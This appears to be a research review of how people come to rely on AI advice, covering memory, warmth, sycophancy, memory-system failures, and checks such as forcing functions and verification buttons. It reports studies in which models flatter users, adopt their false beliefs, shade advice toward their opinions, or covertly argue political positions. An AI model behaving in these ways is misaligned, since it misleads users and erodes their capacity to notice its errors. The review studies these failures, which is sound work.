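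Repeated use may not explain the whole rise. All participants had five sessions, so there was no comparison group with fewer, and each session covered a different topic. The first topic on the researchers' list was an ideal "blueprint" for a future relationship, and the third was setting boundaries with someone in the participant's life. If participants followed that order, the later advice may have been easier to act on.

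At first, users with personalised chatbots were less willing to act on advice. The memory group started 0.34 points below the group without personalisation, and the survey group 0.39 points below. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone before any rapport exists may feel intrusive, but this cannot explain the memory group's low ratings after the first session, when its chatbot had no memories yet. Both personalised versions also had instructions on how to tailor their replies, which the researchers acknowledge may account for the difference. By the last session, the survey group had closed at least half of its gap, while the memory group was still about a quarter of a point behind.

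Participants also reported how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from different sources. By the end of the study, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with all three human sources had fallen since the start in the memory group and the group without personalisation, but comfort with friends and experts held steady in the survey group. The study had no group without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the fall. If it did, it could increase reliance indirectly, because people who stop asking friends and experts lose a way to notice the chatbot's mistakes.

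### What the paperclip test can detect

After the fifth session, Akbulut and colleagues tested over-reliance with a task unrelated to relationships. Participants listed up to twenty physically possible uses for a paperclip. They could open a window containing twenty suggestions from an AI assistant and copy as many as they liked. Ten suggestions were possible, such as resetting a router. The researchers classed the other ten as impossible, including slicing bread and extending a wifi signal. They measured over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions each person used.

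Participants had a strong reason to check each suggestion, because they were told they would earn $0.10 for each valid use and another $2 if every use on their list was valid. Someone who was sure of the rest of their list could therefore expect to earn more by adding a suggestion only if they were more than 95% confident it was valid.

The memory group used 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation, and the survey group used 0.17 more. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Given the standard errors, neither kind of personalisation is likely to have added much more than half a suggestion out of ten.

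The memory group used 0.48 more of the possible suggestions (d = 0.17). That means it accepted correct advice about five percentage points more often and wrong advice about one point more often. The difference between these two increases may be due to chance, and the result for possible suggestions was exploratory, with no correction for the number of outcomes tested, so the figures don't establish that memory slightly improved people's use of advice.

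The test could have detected whether people whose chatbot had remembered them were generally careless about AI suggestions. It could not show whether over-reliance grew during the study, because participants took it only once, after five days of using the chatbot. Everyone also received the same suggestions, which used nothing the chatbot had learned, and an adviser that knows its user might be most persuasive when it uses that knowledge.

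Paperclips are also familiar objects, so participants could recognise most bad suggestions without help, which a user asking about a drug interaction often cannot do. Some of the "impossible" uses are debatable. For example, a steel paperclip can replace a compass needle if it is straightened and magnetised. Finally, people who never opened the window could not copy anything from it, however much they trusted the chatbot.

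### Four weeks with a warmer or colder AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that varied the AI's relationship-seeking behaviour. For the trial, 2,028 adults in the UK signed up to talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that produced this behaviour, including humour, displays of emotion and personal disclosures. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. Each participant talked to one of five versions, with the pattern's strength ranging from −1 to +1. The researchers also randomly varied whether the AI remembered earlier conversations and whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy.

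Every week, participants rated several statements from 0 to 100. The reliance score combined the ratings for two of them, one about wishing they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week.

| Weekly rating | Effect of relationship-seeking AI, compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Effect of personal topics, compared with policy |
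|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |

Relationship-seeking therefore had a large effect on how understood people felt but only slightly increased how much they reported relying on the AI. It did not make the AI seem more helpful. Friendliness alone may not explain the increase in reliance. The same adjustment made the model more sycophantic in standard tests, so the warmer versions may have given people more agreeable advice.

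The trial's main results do not include a trust questionnaire or a test of whether people accepted wrong advice, so they cannot show whether the additional reliance was excessive. The helpfulness ratings are the closest measure of trust.

The effects of warmth on engagement, attachment and seeing the AI as a friend all peaked at a strength of +0.5 and were smaller at +1, where the displays of emotion may have seemed excessive. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 matched a strength of about +0.3, so ordinary chatbots were already close to the level with the greatest effect.

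The one change in reliance over time was a widening gap between people who discussed personal matters and those who discussed policy. The personal group reported more reliance, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. Some gap is unsurprising, because people can act on advice about sleep or a career more easily than on an argument about national policy, but that does not explain why it widened. Over the same period, ratings of how helpful the AI was fell faster in the personal group, even though its reported reliance rose relative to the policy group's.

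Participants noticed when the AI had memory, rating how well it seemed to remember them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without, but memory had little effect on most outcomes. It made people see the AI slightly more as a friend and less as a tool (by 3.0 points), but did not affect how helpful, likeable or engaging they found it. A chatbot's manner alone can also make it feel personalised. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding one.

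### Does a bond with a chatbot count as attachment?

In the four-week trial, two measures of closeness moved in opposite directions. People's sadness that the week's conversations were over increased by an average of 1.9 points a week, mostly because of a rise in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. The shorter study by Akbulut and colleagues used a different measure, asking participants to rate closeness by choosing a picture of two overlapping circles, and found that it rose every day. Whether a study finds that people grow closer to an AI can therefore depend on which feeling it measures and for how long.

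Researchers disagree about whether such feelings amount to attachment, the kind of bond psychologists first described between infants and their carers. According to a summary by the HBS AI Institute, its associate Julian De Freitas argues that they do, since relationships with AI companions draw on the same psychological systems that govern how people give and receive care.

Psychologists usually look for several signs of attachment, such as seeking someone out in distress, feeling safer in their presence and suffering when apart. Kirk and colleagues' main measure covered only the last of these, with a single question about sadness. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as among people in a separate study who had talked to it only once. This behaviour may be a sign of attachment, but it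 may also have been politeness after twenty conversations.

Attachment to a chatbot matters for reliance because it would affect when people ask for advice. Someone who is attached would turn to the chatbot especially when frightened or upset, and may then be in a poor state to check what it says. There is less reason to expect this if the bond is closer to habit or enjoyment.

People also differ in how they respond to the same daily contact. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, but people who started with a stronger desire for company attributed more human qualities to the chatbot (a correlation of 0.40). The study did not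 test advice, but it shows why a link between closeness and reliance would be hard to interpret. Lonely people might feel closer to a chatbot and also ask it for more advice because they have fewer people to ask.

Past experience with one AI may also shape how people see another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had AI companions talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, they began to see it more as they saw their own companions. If trust carries over in the same way, people might trust a new chatbot because of their experience with an old one, even though the two may differ in accuracy.

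### Influence without weeks of contact

People may follow an AI's advice before they have any history with it. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. According to the study's title, the advice "does not improve their well-being". The advice may still have been sound, since good career advice can take years to help. But if one conversation is often enough to make people act, familiarity has less room to increase their reliance.

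Long contact with an AI can also have little influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be less than one point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions about ten times as much.

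The covert chatbot's effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks, so people did not seem to become more receptive to its slant as they got used to it. However, the average includes everyone assigned to that chatbot, and those who rarely mentioned basic income would have heard few of its arguments, while the open conversation was entirely about basic income. The comparison suggests that concentrated argument matters more than how long someone has used the chatbot, but it does not test whether the same argument works better coming from a familiar AI.

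Political opinions may also be harder to change than decisions people have asked for help with. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs wants an answer, while someone using it for something else may hardly notice a passing remark about economic policy.

### What records of real use can show

No experiment on AI advice has covered years of ordinary life, but usage records can. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, collected the chat histories of 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. The histories contained about 141,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Another AI model sorted the personal questions by whether the user wanted the chatbot to settle the matter, which the researchers call "oracle" use, or to help them think it through. For example, asking whether a manager's criticism was unfair is oracle use, while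 asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair is asking for help thinking.

The odds that a given person's question would be an oracle request rose by about 40% a year. Someone who made such requests in half of their personal questions one year would make them in about 58% the next. Each person also sent twice as many messages every year, so the number of oracle requests more than doubled.

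As a share of all messages, however, oracle requests stayed roughly level, partly because people asked the AI to write fewer personal messages for them. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, oracle requests did not clearly increase as a share of either personal questions or all messages. The donors had also qualified for the study by using AI for personal matters, and only 52 of the 139 people who qualified finished it. The records therefore show a change in how some committed users ask personal questions, and that change may not be typical.

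A chat log always contains the AI's answer and sometimes the user's first opinion, but it seldom contains the user's final decision or the correct answer. Researchers can therefore rarely use chat logs to calculate the weight of advice or the deserved weight.

Even a clear rise in reliance is ambiguous without data on accuracy. Suppose a user's errors have a spread of 10 and an AI's errors have a spread of 20, so the user should give its advice a weight of 0.2. A new model then reduces the AI's spread to 10, which raises the correct weight to 0.5. A user who went from a weight of 0.2 to 0.4 would rely on the AI twice as much as before, but would now rely on it too little. Models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, so some of the donors' growing readiness to ask for a verdict may have been justified.

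Researchers can still use logs to correct people's accounts of their own behaviour. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly identified the role in which they used AI most, and they tended to underestimate how often they asked it to decide for them. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap between behaviour and self-perception. The number of personal facts and opinions that people shared grew faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, but the memory group did not rate its conversations as deeper. These discrepancies are a reason to be cautious about Akbulut and colleagues' daily ratings of willingness to act on advice and Kirk and colleagues' weekly reliance score, because both were self-reported.

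A much larger set of records gives some evidence of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used Claude to look for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle fitted this description, compared with under 1% of those on software. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

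These figures measure potential harm. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written for them. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot.

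Both the risk and the signs of actual harm were more common in conversations where the user seemed emotionally attached to the AI. This is some of the most direct evidence connecting closeness to bad outcomes, but it is only a correlation. Signs of a personal crisis were also linked to both, and a crisis may cause both attachment to a chatbot and poor decisions.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over that year, even within the subjects where they were already most frequent. The researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so this increase is not evidence that individual users came to rely on Claude more. The models had changed, and the people who left ratings may have changed too.

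Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with potential for harm, and even to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Their ratings were clearly lower only when they regretted something they had done. A company that judged its chatbot's advice by user approval could therefore miss cases where people were misled and never realised it.

### Repeated use, memory or closeness?

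Memory has had the fairest test of the three possible causes. The trials by Akbulut and Kirk randomly assigned participants to an AI with or without memory, and neither found that memory clearly increased reliance. The main exception is an exploratory result on possible uses for a paperclip. But memory in both trials consisted of summaries of at most a few weeks of conversation. A system with years of records could have a different effect, particularly if it used them to argue for its advice, as the AI did in Rahman and colleagues' single-session experiment on stocks.

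The results for repeated use are more consistent across the groups in Akbulut and colleagues' study, but the test was weaker because the study did not randomly assign anyone to have fewer conversations and measured what people said they would do. Kirk and colleagues had to use two separate studies to compare a month of conversations with a single one. Repeated use plausibly makes people more comfortable acting on an AI's advice, but it is not yet clear how much, or whether the effect continues beyond the first week.

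The best evidence on felt closeness comes from the comparison of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI, because it randomly assigned how the AI behaved. The AI's behaviour affected how people felt about it much more than how much they said they relied on it. Even the small difference in reliance may have come partly from more agreeable advice.

All of these experiments involved far less contact than heavy users have. Kirk and colleagues' participants spent less than three and a half hours talking to the AI over four weeks, and they were paid to do so. Bowen Wan reportedly exchanged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT by choice.

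## Does an AI that knows the user give less accurate advice?

In trials lasting days or weeks, an AI's memory and warmth had little effect on how much people said they relied on it. But people can still end up relying on an AI too much if its advice becomes less accurate and their reliance stays the same. An AI that people use every day often speaks warmly and knows their opinions, and either trait could make it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

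### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations (GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5, Mistral Small and two sizes of Llama 3.1) and tested the original and warm versions on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

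The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The increase also depended on what else the user's message contained.

| User's message | Additional errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
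| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

In the study's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. However, the gap between the two models did not clearly change when users expressed closeness to the model.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These versions made about as many errors as the original models, or fewer. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm.

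A chatbot trained to be warm may therefore make more mistakes, and its users may also be more willing to accept them, as Yazan and colleagues' participants may have been.

It is not clear why warmth reduces accuracy. One suggestion is that training on people's preferences rewards agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only weak support for this in three large preference datasets. The preferred answers were slightly more agreeable on average, but often when agreement was appropriate.

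Developers also use AI systems to grade answers during training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI to write a grading guide for supportiveness, the guide rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. They then trained a small model with guides for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to reward agreement. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% after training with guides for the opposite values.

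### When advice moves towards the user's opinion

More errors and more agreement have different effects on how much weight a user should give an AI's advice. Suppose the user's errors and the AI's errors are independent and both have a standard deviation of 10, so the user should give the advice a weight of 0.5. If warmth only raised the AI's standard deviation to 14, the right weight would fall to 0.34. If the user kept giving the advice a weight of 0.5, the variance of the user's final error would rise from 50 to 74.

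Now suppose that the AI's own estimate is as good as before, but that it sees the user's estimate and moves its advice halfway towards it. If the user says 100 and the AI's own estimate is 140, it advises 120. A user who gives this advice a weight of 0.5 settles on 110, only a quarter of the way to the AI's own estimate. The error variance is then

0.75² × 100 + 0.25² × 100 = 62.5

The user can get the error variance back to 50 only by adopting the shaded advice completely. The formula for the deserved weight gives the same answer, a weight of 1, because the shaded advice has an error variance of 50 and its errors correlate with the user's at 0.71.

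If the AI's advice moves a share s of the way from its own estimate to the user's opinion, a user who gives that advice a weight of w effectively gives the AI's own estimate a weight of only w(1 − s). When s is more than one half, the user can't get the full benefit even by adopting the advice completely.

| How far the AI moves towards the user | Error variance at weight 0.5 | Error variance at weight 1 |
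|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 | 100 |
| Halfway | 62.5 | 50 |
| 80% of the way | 82 | 68 |
| All the way | 100 | 100 |

The weight of advice is therefore misleading when the advice depends on the user's opinion. If an AI that is as accurate as the user shades its advice halfway toward the user's opinion, a user who adopts the advice completely does better than one who gives it a weight of 0.5. A researcher who measured these weights might conclude that the first user relied on the AI too much and the second by the right amount. The shading harms users by removing part of the correction they would otherwise have received.

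Shading can also make users too confident. People without feedback tend to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Shading halves the typical gap between the two estimates, from about 14 to about 7. A user who assumed the estimates were independent and equally accurate would infer from a gap of 7 that each had a spread of only 5. They would expect their final answer to have an error variance of 12.5, but the actual variance would be 62.5.

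### What profiles add

An AI that already knows what a user thinks can slant its advice even when the user doesn't state an opinion. Jain, Park and colleagues tested this with real users' chat histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

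Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
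| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

The dilemmas were not the students' own, so their histories had little bearing on who was in the wrong. In three models, the profile had a larger effect than the conversations it was based on, perhaps because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Some of the effect of conversations may come from their length, because Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the user.

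All five models were released in 2025, the newest, GPT 5.1, in November. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested fourteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users and counted how often each model validated a claim that needed correction or qualification. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised this rate by an average of 7.0 percentage points. A profile of someone else hardly changed it.

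The rate rose for every model, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the rate averaged only 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than with no context. How users expressed themselves mattered more than whether the model had a profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those that seemed open to it.

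In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short lists of memories about a user, then asked them questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed 97% of the sycophancy tests. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed 87.5% and Gemini 3 Pro failed all of them.

The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often memory distorts ordinary advice. They also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any answer was sycophantic. If failures were spread evenly across the questions, GPT-5.2's 59% could mean that as few as about 26% of its individual answers failed. But turning memory off substantially reduced failures, so the memories caused many of them.

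The average increase of 7 points is a better guide to what a profile typically adds, although it too comes from fictional users and messages designed to invite agreement. Some newer models resist this pressure well, but all the models in these tests date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

### How memory can lose a correction

An AI can resist a user's misconception in one conversation and adopt it in a later one. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues demonstrated this in *Recalling Too Well* (March 2026) with simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception to an assistant. They then asked a model a question on the same point, giving it either the entire earlier conversation or only the notes a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the wrong one the misconception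 favoured.

| What GPT-5.2 saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The moral questions had two options each and came from a collection where people strongly agreed on the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar problem, and its rate was 1.6% when given the conversation and 40.2% when given Mem0's notes.

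The main cause seems to be how the systems choose what to store. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure their cold, and the assistant explains that viruses cause colds. A system that takes notes mainly from the user's messages may store the belief about antibiotics and drop the explanation. Months later, the model receives the belief as a fact about the user, with no record of the correction.

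To test this explanation, Bensal and colleagues varied how the assistant responded to the misconception. With Zep, which stores some of what the assistant said, the rate on moral questions was 24.8% after a supportive assistant and 15.7% after a critical one. With Mem0, the two rates were nearly the same (43.7% and 42.1%), but the rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction in their own words. A user who silently accepts a correction may therefore leave the mistake in the AI's memory.

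Memory can also fix the model's mistakes. When the simulated user held the right view, Mem0's notes corrected about 87% of the moral answers GPT-5.2 initially got wrong. But GPT-5.2 was right about 95% of the time without any context, and the more accurate an AI is, the more it stands to lose by deferring to its users. At these rates, the notes would improve its accuracy only if users were right about 90% of the time or more. That figure is rough because the model initially got only about ten of the 200 questions wrong.

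A model can still answer wrongly when its memory system has kept the correction. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems with two models. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and 56% to 63% of the time with it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49% to between 26% and 36%. In one example, the model must say whether the Great Wall is visible from space after retrieving a user's remark that they learned at school that it was. With three of the systems, more than 60% of Qwen3-8B's errors across the benchmark occurred even though the system had retrieved the information needed for a correct answer.

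Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that the models they examined gave memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the internal weighting that affects how much each part of the text contributes to a model's answer. Memory systems also retrieved irrelevant notes when returning none would have been better. Attention is only a rough measure of influence, but this pattern could help explain why a stray remark stored in memory can outweigh the user's question.

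### When knowing the user improves advice

An AI that forgot everything would avoid these errors but give worse advice on many personal questions. It could not plan meals around an allergy the user had mentioned a month earlier, or remember that they had already tried a treatment.

Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions that depended on remembered details about the user. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of the relevant memories on only 2% of these questions, while GPT-5.2, the model most resistant to sycophancy, failed on 23%. Across all 18 models, resisting sycophancy and using relevant memories were only weakly related, so the two may not inevitably conflict.

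Simple fixes that reduce sycophancy also tend to make models worse at questions that need memory. When the researchers gave models only the memories that closely resembled the question, the average rate of sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. They got a better balance with an automatically optimised prompt, which instructed models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts.

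Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. When the model had access to the full conversation, this instruction raised its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on questions where evidence contradicted a memory. But it lowered performance by 13 to 21 points on tasks that needed personalisation. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made its answers worse overall.

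Changing what the system stores worked better. Bensal and colleagues compared three changes to Mem0, using GPT-5.2's answers to the moral questions and a separate test of how well the system recalled past conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Switched to the wrong moral answer | Correct on recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
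| Notes that include the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The best version preserved both the misconception and its correction without reducing recall. It is still unfinished because the summaries could not be updated as new information arrived. The version that included the assistant's replies often recorded those replies as the user's own views.

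The overall effect of knowing the user depends on how much useful information the AI gains and how far it shades its advice towards the user's opinion. Suppose a user's errors have a spread of 10, and personal details reduce the AI's spread from 12 to 8. The weight its advice deserves rises from 0.41 to 0.61, and the lowest possible error variance falls from 59 to 39. If the AI also moves its advice halfway towards the user's opinion, a user who gives it a weight of 0.61 has an error variance of 54. This is still slightly better than before the AI knew the user, but the shading removes three quarters of the improvement.

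### Do users notice?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first showed how common such agreement is. Eleven models endorsed the user's actions in 51% of disputes where a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". The most popular human reply pointed out that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

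The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On seven-point scales, those whose AI endorsed their actions felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

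Nobody can say who was at fault in those conflicts. But the pattern was the same in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined being someone the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. These people preferred the less accurate advice, at least by the community's standard.

Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many apparently did not recognise its agreement as flattery. In one experiment, those who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its sycophancy. However, Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with criticism, so some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking an adviser that criticised them. A neutral adviser might have lost less of their trust.

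A warm, human-like style did not change how much sycophancy affected people's judgements. It did reduce how much sycophancy increased their trust in the adviser's integrity, though this result was only just significant. This fits the finding in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* that people trust a complimentary model less when it also adopts their opinions. People may notice sycophancy more easily when the adviser is obviously friendly than when its tone is neutral.

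Participants trusted the reply less and rated it lower in quality when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but its sycophancy affected their judgements just as much. The weight-of-advice measure leaves out cases where the adviser agrees with the person being advised, so it would miss much of this influence.

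## Which interventions bring reliance closer to accuracy?

People often mistake an AI's agreement for objectivity, so they may need help deciding when to follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most attempts to help into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that give them a better idea of how reliable the AI is.

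An intervention brings reliance closer to accuracy if it lowers acceptance of wrong advice by more than it lowers acceptance of correct advice. One that lowers both equally only makes people more suspicious. Even an intervention that meets this criterion can reduce users' accuracy if the adviser is usually right, because there is little wrong advice to reject. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, an intervention lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points and acceptance of correct advice by 5. It raises users' accuracy by 7.5 points if the adviser is right half the time, but lowers it by 2.5 points if the adviser is right 90% of the time.

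### Steps that force people to think

Doctors sometimes use a checklist or pause deliberately before settling on a diagnosis. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

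Participants chose which ingredient to remove from a meal with help from an AI. Some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people agreed with it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time if they had to take an extra step. The extra steps also raised how often people found the right ingredient for these meals from 8% to 27%. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, which means much of the harm from wrong advice remained.

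The extra steps made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the extra steps and 56% without them. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, these totals imply that the extra steps lowered accuracy on those meals from roughly 72% to 67%. That loss was much smaller than the gain on the other meals, but it affected three times as many meals, so the two nearly cancelled out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and participants had behaved the same way, the extra steps would have lowered overall accuracy by two to three percentage points.

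Participants found the system more complex with the extra steps, and those who liked and trusted it more did worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more from the steps on the full task of choosing both ingredients. When the AI was wrong, the steps raised their success rate from 2% to 11%. The rate for other participants rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

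Later tests have had mixed results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested an approach in which the AI gave its reasoning but withheld its answer. The 400 participants answered difficult questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o, half of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. When the advice conflicted with people's first answer, withholding the AI's answer lowered acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 37% and acceptance of correct advice from 66% to 58%, though the drop for correct advice could be due to chance.

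The same participants also estimated the number of beans in a jar. For some of them, the AI left out the last step of its calculation, so they had to finish it themselves. Compared with people who saw the full calculation, fewer of them moved at all towards unhelpful advice (57% versus 85%), but fewer also moved towards helpful advice (67% versus 91%). Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

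Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written drafts and the plans behind them. Before judging a draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to answer what-if questions about changing a step, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions missed errors least often and those who answered what-if questions missed them most often, but neither group differed reliably from people who did no exercise. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group with no exercise. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so their opinions are a poor guide to which exercise to use.

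Forced deliberation can also fail with serious decisions. The literature review in *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective among people who did not enjoy demanding thought. More time to think may not help a person who lacks the knowledge to spot an error.

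### Giving people a way to check

A tool that checks claims can supply knowledge that users lack. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested one with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the assistant one question from a prepared list and received false information in reply. In one example, the assistant said that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

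The researchers randomly varied how conversational the assistant was and whether people could check its reply. One group had no way to check, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third group could click a button to find out whether evidence supported the reply, and a fourth had to click it before continuing.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that this is because a conversational style makes people less likely to think of the assistant as a machine that cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions, a belief that would otherwise have made them more sceptical.

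The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked the button became more sceptical, and they were less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to check did so (fewer than 60 of about 120 people, if the four groups were about the same size). An optional button therefore leaves most users unprotected. Requiring the check would reach everyone, but it would add a step to every answer, including the correct ones.

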